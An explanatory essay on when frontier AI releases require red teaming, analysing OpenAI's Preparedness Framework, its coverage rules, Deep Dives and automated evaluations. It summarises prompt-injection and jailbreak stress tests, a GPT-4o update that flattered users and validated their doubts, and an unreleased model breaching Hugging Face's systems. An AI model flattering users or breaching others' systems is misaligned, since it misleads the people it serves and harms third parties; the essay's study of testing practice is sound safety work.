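# When to require red teaming before a frontier model release, and how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework decides

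## What red teaming is and what it means to require it

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make the model or its safeguards fail, so that its developer learns of the failures before anyone else does. The attackers can be people or programs. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, usually red team a release candidate (the version they propose to ship) and later describe the results in a system card, a public document about the model's tests and safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates OpenAI's use of outside testers to the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

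A company may red team every model out of habit, without being required to, and can then stop whenever it likes. A requirement can come from the company's own published policy or from a law. Its wording matters a lot because the term "red teaming" is loosely defined.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) borrows a general definition of red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset. *STAR* (2024), a research paper on red teaming language models, uses the term for any method that probes a system adversarially. On that view, red teaming differs from ordinary use in its intent to draw out bad behaviour. Both an attack program running overnight and four months of work by a hundred specialists would qualify. Ahmad and colleagues classify red teaming by method (manual,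 automated or a mixture) and by who does it (a company's own staff or outsiders). They also list several purposes, including discovering new risks, testing protections, adding expertise that the developer lacks and obtaining an independent opinion.

### What it is confused with

An automated capability evaluation measures what a model can do by grading it on a fixed set of tasks, which produces a score that a company can compare across models. One example is TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates in biology wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and added three questions to each about an experiment that had gone wrong. Twelve independent experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, a level fixed in advance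 that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. The test involved no attacks, and the score measures only how well the model answered the 156 questions.

A safeguard stress test is a narrow form of red teaming. It tests whether a particular protection prevents a particular outcome, and it produces a list of ways around the protection or a rate at which attacks succeed. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools, ran such a test on Astra using 1,810 attacks. Each hid instructions in material the model would read while working, such as a web page, to try to get the model to follow them. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure measures how dangerous the model would be without its protections. To measure that, a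 developer has to test a version that seldom refuses, and a good result on one kind of test is no evidence about the other.

Monitoring after release covers real users' activity and produces alerts, blocked accounts and reports of new attack methods. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary international reporting scheme, places safety evaluations before the deployment phase and monitoring within it. Monitoring can catch things that no tester thought of, but only after someone has tried them on the live product. Red teaming involves a similar trade-off. Ahmad and colleagues note that only tests on the released system fully reflect the protections in force, but that their findings arrive after users have access.

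### The GPT-4o exercise, from recruitment to automated test

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024 is among the better documented exercises. The model's ability to listen and reply in speech was new, so the company had little experience of how it might go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external testers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Their self-reported fields included chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, law and linguistics. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff choose such a group by first setting out the open questions about the model and the threats they have in mind (who might harm whom, and how), then looking for people who know those areas.

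Testing ran in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first, ten people tested early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. These could handle only a single exchange. In the second, 30 people tested checkpoints with the first safety measures in place, and in the third, 65 tested later checkpoints and candidate models with improved safety measures. In the fourth, 65 people spoke to the final candidates in real time through the iPhone app, as a customer would. These numbers add up to 170, so some testers presumably took part in more than one phase.

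Testing covered several versions because an early checkpoint can show what the model does before safety training, while there is still time to act on the findings. But as Ahmad and colleagues point out, some of those findings will be obsolete by launch. An early version may also understate what the finished model can do.

OpenAI asked the testers to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and attack the protections as they developed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a typical report in an OpenAI campaign contains the prompt, the model's output, the type of risk, a severity rating and notes on how the tester chose that rating. Staff then compare the examples with the company's policies. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model.

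For example, during testing the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by training the model on a small set of approved voices and building a classifier, a second program that checks the audio as the model generates it and cuts off any reply in the wrong voice. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal test set, and 96% of the English replies it flagged were real deviations. It also cut off some conversations in other languages unnecessarily. Because OpenAI produced these figures using its own examples, they are decent evidence that the known fault was under control but weaker evidence about voices or conditions outside the test set.

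OpenAI also used the testers' data to build automated tests that it could run again on later versions. In one, which checked whether the model declines to identify a person by voice, the share of correct refusals rose from 83% for an early version to 98% for the released one. Reusing data this way is quick and inexpensive, but a later case suggests that some information can be lost when testers' work is turned into automated tests. Deep research is an OpenAI agent that browses the web and writes reports. For OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), testers tried to obtain risky advice, such as help in planning an attack, from several models and ranked the answers by safety. They rated the smaller model o3-mini slightly safer than deep research, which won 45.4% of the comparisons between the two. When OpenAI turned the same conversations into an automated evaluation, deep research did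 better than o3-mini. The two methods thus disagreed on which model was safer, though the small margin in the human ranking means this doesn't prove the automated version wrong.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, relied far more on programs. OpenAI used attacker models, including an automated agent called GPT-Red, to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models' refusals, and ran those prompts against Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, to check whether Astra could also resist attacks it hadn't trained on. Other attackers held conversations and changed their approach after each answer. In that test, a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. People still took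 part in the testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined pre-release versions partly by hand, and the firm Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

*Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post from the same week, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results look good, but comparisons of this type call for some caution. OpenAI says it expects older models to score low on the system card's fixed jailbreak set, because attackers designed the prompts to break those models.

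The 2024 and 2026 exercises also serve somewhat different purposes. A program can try a known line of attack thousands of times, which would be impractical for a group of people. It is much less clear that a program would have detected the voice imitation, because nobody had thought to write a test for it until it happened. Ahmad and colleagues find outside human testers most useful in that situation, where a system is new and no reliable benchmark exists yet. But OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that its expert red teaming did not comprehensively evaluate all possible risks, and that its choice of testers had probably influenced what they looked for.

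### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main written policy on such testing is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version is dated 15 April 2025. The framework aims to track frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and to have safeguards ready before a model with those capabilities reaches the public. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, which could make weapons easier to create or use; cybersecurity, where a model could find and exploit software weaknesses at scale; and AI self-improvement, where a model could speed up AI research beyond people's ability to oversee it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* lists the areas in the first version, from December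 2023, as cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and autonomy. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a further revision was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early October 2026.

Because the framework sets a high bar for harm, a duty to test under it would not cover much of what the GPT-4o testers examined. A model that imitates its user's voice could help a fraudster, but it would not plausibly kill thousands of people. The same goes for bias, erotic content and copyright. OpenAI tests for these problems under other policies.

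### Mandatory, triggered and discretionary tests

A mandatory test is required for every release a rule covers, whatever earlier results show. The framework contains one, a suite of automated capability evaluations that every covered model goes through before deployment. A triggered test becomes required once a stated condition is met. For example, a rule could require a developer to bring in biologists whenever a candidate model scored above 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, and anyone who knew the score would know whether the rule applied. A discretionary test takes place only if a named person or body chooses to run it.

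Some tests are discretionary even though they are worded as if a condition triggers them. In the framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside parties to test its safeguards by attacking them "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and if high-quality testing is available. Because the first condition depends on OpenAI's own judgement, an outsider with every test result still could not tell whether the testing was required. The framework treats expert red teaming of a model's capabilities in much the same way, as one of several more resource-intensive checks, called Deep Dives, that an internal group can recommend.

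Besides the kind of test, a red teaming rule has to specify which particular test it requires, which releases it covers, who carries out the test, and who may waive it. Two imaginary companies show how much such rules can differ.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases? | Every new model and every update | New flagship models |
| Which test? | Open-ended attacks, with and without safeguards | A fixed set of known jailbreaks |
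| By whom? | Outside specialists | Its own staff, using an attack program |
| Who may waive it? | The board, in writing | The head of the product |

Both companies can truthfully say they red team before release, and both have a mandatory test. But Company B could substantially change a released model without testing it again. Ahmad and colleagues observe that models change often in production, so old findings may no longer apply. Company B's fixed set of jailbreaks would also miss a new kind of fault. Its testers answer to the company whose product they are judging, a conflict of interest that outside testers reduce. The test is also nearly optional in practice, because the person who wants the launch can cancel it.

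OpenAI's own documents show the same gap between describing red teaming and requiring it. In its Hiroshima filing, published on 15 April 2025, the same day as the framework's second version, OpenAI writes that it "employs rigorous red-teaming processes" to evaluate models and systems before deployment. The filing mentions outside experts among the testers and allows for both human and automated attacks, but it does not specify which models and systems are tested. It names nobody who could waive the work because it describes a practice and creates no obligation. The framework requires the automated suite for every covered release but leaves expert red teaming to judgement, so anyone who read the filing as a promise would expect more than OpenAI had committed to do.

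## Which releases the Preparedness Framework covers

The framework requires only one test, a suite of automated capability evaluations, and only for "covered deployments", meaning the new or updated releases within its scope. OpenAI can release anything else without running the suite, and so without producing a score that might lead to expert red teaming. Section 3.2 of version 2 defines the scope in about half a page, and several of its terms are open to interpretation.

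### The general test and its examples

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability ..." and whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that records how well the protections against those risks work. Each tracked area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm.

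A release can therefore fall outside the framework because the model is too weak to come near a threshold, or because OpenAI has already documented protections against its risks. Suppose an earlier model reached High in biology and OpenAI documented its safeguards. A successor with similar abilities and the same safeguards would add no unaddressed risk, so on the general test alone it would need no new evaluation.

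The section then gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use;
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as opening it to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
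- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The examples don't fit the general test perfectly. The imaginary successor above would not meet the test, but the first example would cover it if it counts as a frontier model. OpenAI does not define "frontier model" in the framework, so the framework's coverage depends a good deal on how the company uses the phrase.

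Updates are harder still, because the evaluations are meant to detect significant increases in capability. If OpenAI does not run them, it has to notice an increase some other way, perhaps from ordinary benchmarks or from staff who use the model. That may well work for coding, which a developer has commercial reasons to measure, but it seems less likely to work for hands-on laboratory biology, where a jump in ability might not show up in any of the product team's tests.

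A footnote in the Preparedness Framework limits its coverage of models that OpenAI derives from an existing one by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data) or quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes less computing power to run). If OpenAI has found that the parent model does not cross a High threshold, the derived model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" could mean new safeguards, new evaluations or both. The footnote probably exempts these models from testing, since it is in a section on the scope of testing, but the wording is ambiguous.

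When it is unclear whether the framework covers a release, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision. The framework's section on coverage does not specify who must bring such cases to the group, and a product team that sees nothing ambiguous about its update would have no reason to ask. OpenAI also does not promise to publish a finding that a release falls outside the framework, so outsiders will mostly see the decisions that led to testing.

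### What the 2023 version required

The first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed OpenAI to running evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". That included every increase in effective compute of more than a factor of two and every major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with ten times its predecessor's effective compute would pass three doublings (at two, four and eight times), so on a strict reading OpenAI would have to run at least three rounds of evaluation before training ended.

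This rule appears in the section on the Scorecard, a running table of each model's risk levels. The governance section also commits OpenAI to evaluating checkpoints periodically during training, and its Preparedness team to sending a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board, although the recipients could change that interval.

Version 2 has neither the compute rule nor the monthly report. It retains testing during development only where OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, in which case the company selects a checkpoint to evaluate. None of the twelve entries in the change log mentions the compute rule, so readers can only infer why OpenAI dropped it. One possible reason is OpenAI's observation in the introduction that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. If so,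 a model could become much more dangerous without a doubling of compute, although the 2023 wording on non-trivial changes and algorithmic breakthroughs would presumably still have applied.

The change had two benefits. Version 2 names opening an existing model to fine-tuning and publishing its weights, which use no training compute but can greatly alter what outsiders can do with the model. It also specifies that evaluations happen before each covered deployment, whereas the 2023 text used only the word "continually".

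OpenAI gave up a trigger that its own staff could apply without first judging the danger. Outsiders would have needed the company's compute figures to check it, so the loss to public accountability was smaller than it may look. The loss is also small for flagship models, because version 2 covers every frontier model planned for external release. It matters more for updates, which now require testing only if someone suspects a significant increase. A rule could combine the two approaches by requiring evaluation at each doubling of compute and before each covered deployment.

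OpenAI has since moved towards reviewing models at more points. One of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then wrote on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Six weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. By 18 November, a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to external release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

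Reviews at each stage would remove some of the guesswork about whether a new model is dangerous enough to test. A company would still have to decide when a modified version of a released model is new enough to go through the stages again. OpenAI's most detailed public answer to that question is in section 3.2 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

### Three releases put through the test

A new flagship such as Astra falls within the framework whatever its expected scores, because it is a frontier model meant for external release. It is also covered under the general test. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity because, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The only real judgement is which checkpoint to test during development.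 OpenAI had determined only on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

Suppose that OpenAI distils a small, cheap model from Astra. The footnote's exemption would not apply, because Astra is well past High. But the framework would not automatically cover the small model. It may not count as a frontier model, and the general test excludes releases whose risks an existing Safeguards Report addresses. So the SAG, or whoever decides before the case reaches it, would have to judge whether Astra's report holds for the small model. Some protections, such as identity checks on customers and programs that monitor their requests, operate outside the model and could carry over unchanged. Refusals depend on the model itself, so someone would need to check that the small model had acquired them along with Astra's capabilities.

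If the parent had stayed below High, the footnote would ordinarily exempt the same small model. OpenAI sets thresholds separately for each tracked area, so a parent could be High in cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement. The footnote refers only to "a High capability threshold", which leaves open whether the exemption could still apply in the area where the parent was below High.

In the third release, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model. The model itself is unchanged, but customers can now train it further on data they choose, and section 3.2 lists this as a possible reason for coverage. The footnote does not apply here, because it refers to models that "we" fine-tune, meaning OpenAI itself.

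OpenAI must judge whether the existing reports still reasonably apply, and the answer could differ between the two. It aims to measure capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the Capabilities Report may already describe roughly what a customer would have after training the refusals away. The report might still understate the capabilities of a model that a customer had trained for a particular harmful task. The Safeguards Report is less likely to still apply. If it relies on refusals, and customers can weaken them through training, its conclusions no longer describe the product on sale. OpenAI could reasonably find that monitoring and customer checks compensate for weaker refusals, but it would need some evidence, and gathering it would involve much of the work the framework requires for the releases it covers.

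### Arguments over the exemption

The case for exempting derived models is fairly strong on the framework's own terms. A small model usually knows less than the large one it imitates, and lowering a model's precision does not normally make it more capable. If the large model could not give meaningful help towards severe harm, a weaker copy should not be able to either, even if it refuses less often. Running the full suite on every variant would also take effort that OpenAI could put into testing models near a threshold. The company cites the pace of its releases as a reason for preferring automated evaluations.

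But the argument depends on the parent model's test result being right. OpenAI regards any one-time measurement of a frontier model's capability as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more. If testers underestimated the parent, the same error carries over to every derived model the exemption covers.

Repeated updates cause a separate problem, because each might look minor beside the one before while the last differs greatly from the version OpenAI originally tested. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. The footnote does not specify which version to measure an increase against. Using the last version that went through the suite would prevent this drift and would be easy to add to the rule.

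Fine-tuning is also a much broader category than quantization. It includes brief adjustments of tone, but it could arguably include extensive further training that teaches a model to reason or use new tools. The proviso about significant increases ought to cover the extensive kind, but in practice that depends on people noticing the increase without the evaluations designed to reveal it.

OpenAI cites no measurements in support of the exemption. A direct test would run the suite on a range of parent models and the models derived from them, with refusals removed from both, and count how often a derived model scored meaningfully higher. A second comparison, with the safeguards left on, would show how often refusals or other safety behaviour had deteriorated, but the exemption depends only on the first. Two releases from April 2025 show something about how OpenAI treats models it does not consider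 major steps, but neither provides these figures.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Company spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report that AllSides (2025) reproduces in part. OpenAI may still have evaluated the model, since a company can test without publishing the results, but outsiders had no system card describing what it had tested.

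GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at some things. *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*, a news item on a DeepLearning.AI forum, reports that the model solved 54.6% of the coding tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, well ahead of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. If "frontier" means better than the model it replaces, GPT-4.1 qualifies. OpenAI presumably meant something narrower, such as its most capable model overall. By that standard the spokesperson's answer is defensible, because o1 was already available and better coding does not by itself imply a greater ability to cause severe harm.

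GPT-4.1 mini complicates any rule that relies on size or price. According to the same DeepLearning.AI item, it performs comparably to GPT-4o at 83% lower cost. A cheap model can thus match the previous year's flagship, so as flagships become more dangerous, the cheap models that later match them will too. This holds whether or not OpenAI produced GPT-4.1 mini by distillation.

GPT-4.1 was released under the 2023 version of the framework, because version 2 came out the day after the launch. An outsider could not tell from benchmark scores whether the model's effective compute had more than doubled. OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and discloses the results. In the framework itself, OpenAI commits to publishing results for "major deployments", another term that it does not define.

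Some safety results for GPT-4.1 did become public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against jailbreak prompts that came from people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, where it trailed GPT-4o-mini and o3. So a model can improve at coding and still resist some attacks less well than a smaller, older one. The framework treats this as a serious problem only if the model is capable enough that a jailbreak could contribute to severe harm. Customers who build products on the model worry about much smaller harms, and the low score would have been useful to them at launch.

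### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of the framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April.

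The framework's exemption appears to fit this update closely. In version 2, OpenAI writes that even its most advanced models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which puts GPT-4o below the High capability threshold. The update trained that model further, and nothing suggests that this made it significantly better at biology, hacking or AI research.

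*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes three kinds of evidence OpenAI had before launch. Offline evaluations, which test a model before it reaches users, did not detect the model's sycophancy. Human testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy, and some reported that the model seemed slightly "off". Users responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions, and this persuaded the company to launch.

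The cause makes that choice look worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's training draws on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to enjoy agreement, at least at first, so a model trained to win approval will probably do well in a short trial that measures approval. The A/B tests were therefore poorly suited to revealing this fault and came close to rewarding it. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it was more independent of user approval.

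OpenAI used human testers before the launch, and some of them noticed that something seemed off, so a duty to use testers would not have been enough to prevent it. The testers had no clear question to answer, and no rule gave their doubts enough weight to delay the release. A requirement to red team each update for sycophancy would have supplied the question, but it would also have needed to specify what happens when testers are uneasy and the quantitative results look good.

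### Harms that full coverage would miss

The Preparedness suite would not have caught this fault even if every update had to go through it. OpenAI designs those evaluations to measure the most a model can do in three areas when someone tries hard to misuse it. Sycophancy appears in ordinary conversation, and a model can become much more sycophantic while its biology and cybersecurity scores stay the same.

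Sycophancy is unlikely ever to become a tracked category under OpenAI's criteria. They require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible in the same way with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or irremediable. Researchers could surely measure sycophancy, but it is much harder to show that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that it has no feasible remedy, since OpenAI could start withdrawing the faulty update within three days. A harm spread thinly across a very large number of users can be serious in total and still fail these criteria.

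Persuasion is a less clear-cut case. The 2023 version tracked it, rating a model High if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed it from Version 2, saying that persuasion does not fit the new criteria and that many of its risks need answers from society as a whole. The company instead handles it through usage policies, investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

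*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that society could not cope with persuasion at the old Critical level even with warning, and that a preparedness policy should track risks long before they become problems. This argument is convincing for the top of the scale, where the harm could plausibly be severe and new, but less so for everyday influence. The 2023 persuasion category would probably not have caught the GPT-4o update, because its sample tests measured whether a model could change people's beliefs or actions, while a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what people already think.

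OpenAI has partly returned to the subject in other documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on emerging legal requirements, includes headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. When announcing that document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI also revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the Model Spec's five core values now include honesty, and under the revised text, models should help users make their own decisions. Both are directly relevant to sycophancy, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

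## How automated test results decide whether experts test the model

Once OpenAI decides that the Preparedness Framework covers a release, automated tests come first, and experts test the model's capabilities only if asked. Sections 3.1 and 3.3 of version 2 describe this order.

### From scores to a finding

Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI runs a suite of automated tests it calls Scalable Evaluations. These tests use proxy tasks in place of dangerous ones that can't be tried safely. For example, OpenAI can't watch novices build a pathogen with a model's help, so it tests how well the model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Each evaluation has its own indicative threshold, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench.

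The scores should reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses a version that rarely refuses and aims to test it with the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory and further attempts). If the company plans to publish a model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model before testing, because outsiders could do the same. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

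Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how readers interpret them, and submit it to the SAG, which then has three main options:

- find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend safeguards if OpenAI has not already put them in place and assessed them;
- find that the model has not crossed one, and recommend no further action;
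- ask for a Deep Dive, because it needs more evidence before it can make a recommendation.

A Deep Dive can consist of expert red teaming, consultations, a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside evaluator or anything else the SAG requests. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini became the first models launched under version 2. OpenAI reports that the SAG found both below High in all three tracked areas.

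The SAG considers the scores in reaching its finding but isn't bound by them. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the SAG "may conclude" that the model is below High, but it can still ask for a Deep Dive. If a score reaches its threshold, the SAG can recommend safeguards without asking for a Deep Dive first.

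Some judgement is unavoidable because test results often conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the model with human specialists on two biology tests. The model scored below the median expert (42%) on 108 questions about repairing published laboratory protocols, but above the median expert (22.1%) on 350 virology questions. A rule that required expert testing after any high score would apply to this model, while a rule that required high scores on every test would not.

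### What the wording requires

OpenAI writes that every covered model "undergoes" the automated suite, but only that the SAG's next steps "can include" a Deep Dive. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it deems that the deployment "warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". The SAG also "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence it receives.

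Even when automated scores suggest that a model has reached or is close to Critical capability, the SAG "retains discretion over when to request" a Deep Dive. So a model that appeared able to break into well-defended systems without human help would not automatically go to expert testers. OpenAI went further than this rule requires when it used outside testers on Astra, a Critical-level model, but it could stop using them without amending the framework.

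OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 makes no firmer commitment. It states that OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, which can include independent evaluations and attacks on the safeguards of models near a new risk tier.

OpenAI could make this a triggered test with little redrafting, by requiring outside experts to test any model that reaches an indicative threshold. It could then no longer skip an expert test from which it would learn little, for example when a new model closely resembles one it already treats as High. An exception could cover that case, provided OpenAI had to record each use of the exception.

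### OpenAI's reasons for relying on automated tests

OpenAI runs automated tests first mainly because it wanted evaluations that could keep up with its more frequent releases. An automated suite can run on every candidate model, while expert studies take longer and depend on a limited number of specialists.

OpenAI also promised to continue expert-led Deep Dives to make sure that the automated tests "are measuring the right things". To find out whether the tests wrongly clear dangerous models, experts have to examine some of the cleared models. But section 3.3 recommends a Deep Dive only when the SAG needs more evidence for a recommendation about a particular model, and a model with low scores may not create that need. The framework's introduction calls for "periodic" deeper checks but sets no interval, so OpenAI could go a long time without one and still comply.

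### What a score can establish

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that a model's failure on some evaluations can help rule out that it has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. For example, a model is unlikely to guide a novice through a laboratory protocol if it cannot repair one on paper, but even if it can, it may be of little help to someone with poor technique and contaminated samples.

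OpenAI applied this reasoning in detail to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It uses one benchmark for each skill. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text. In Cyber Range, it must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. CVE-Bench measures how reliably it finds and exploits real flaws in web applications.

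OpenAI considers strong results on all three cybersecurity tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because each test is easier or narrower than a real operation. The capture-the-flag puzzles follow paths their designers scripted. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range networks have no active defenders and fewer distractions than a network in daily use.

OpenAI maintains in both frameworks that a test score is only a lower bound on a model's capability, so a low score alone can't show that the model is below a threshold. OpenAI must also assume that the testers came close to the model's full ability. It can allow for error by setting its indicative thresholds well below the level that worries it. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify how large they are.

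### How many dangerous models a screen would miss

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in using automated tests as a screen. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of OpenAI's performance.

Suppose a developer makes 20 covered releases a year, and 2 of them cross a capability threshold. Its screen flags 90% of the models that cross (the screen's sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 models that cross and 3.6 of the 18 others. If experts test every flagged model, they test 5.4 releases a year instead of 20.

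The screen also misses an average of 0.2 dangerous models a year. Over five years, ten models cross a threshold. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 65%. With a sensitivity of 99%, that chance falls to about 10%.

| Sensitivity of the screen | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Expert tests a year | Chance of at least one miss in five years |
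|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 5.4 | 65% |
| 99% | 20% | 5.6 | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 11.0 | 10% |
| No screen, experts test everything | n/a | 20 | 0%, if experts never miss |

A developer would want the results in the second row, but getting them takes better tests. It is easier to raise sensitivity by lowering the indicative thresholds, but that also flags more harmless models. The third row shows a fairly bad case, in which the screen wrongly flags half of the harmless models. Even then, experts test only 11 releases a year, a little over half the total.

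Experts can also miss dangerous models. If they recognise 95% of the dangerous models they examine, testing all 20 releases still leaves a 40% chance of at least one miss in five years. If they test only the models flagged by the 90% screen, that chance is 79%. Expert testing of every release would therefore help considerably in this example, but would be far from guaranteeing safety.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful. A company puts its successive models through similar tests, so a weakness in the tests that hides one model's ability may well hide the next one's. For a given sensitivity, this makes five years without a miss more likely than calculated, but a developer that misses one dangerous model is also likely to miss several.

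A developer would also have difficulty measuring its screen's sensitivity. In the first row, the screen clears 14.6 releases a year, of which only 0.2 are dangerous. If experts checked three cleared releases a year at random, they would find a dangerous model that the screen had missed about once every 24 years. The developer would probably learn more by having experts check models that scored just below a threshold, or by running the automated suite on a model that experts have already judged dangerous.

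The way a developer combines test results also affects which models it flags. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it was the first model to meet the thresholds on all three cyber benchmarks. Suppose that a model that is truly High has a 97% chance of meeting each threshold, and that the benchmarks' errors are independent. A rule that requires all three passes would then flag only about 91% of truly High models. Requiring at least two passes would raise this above 99%, but would also produce more false alarms. The SAG also considers other evidence, so it is not bound by either rule.

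### Why automated tests underestimate models

OpenAI does not publish a miss rate for its test suite, but its system cards from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways a model's score can fall below its real ability. Most of the evidence below comes from those cards. It is credible because OpenAI is admitting weaknesses in its own tests, but independent measurements would be more useful for judging how large those weaknesses are.

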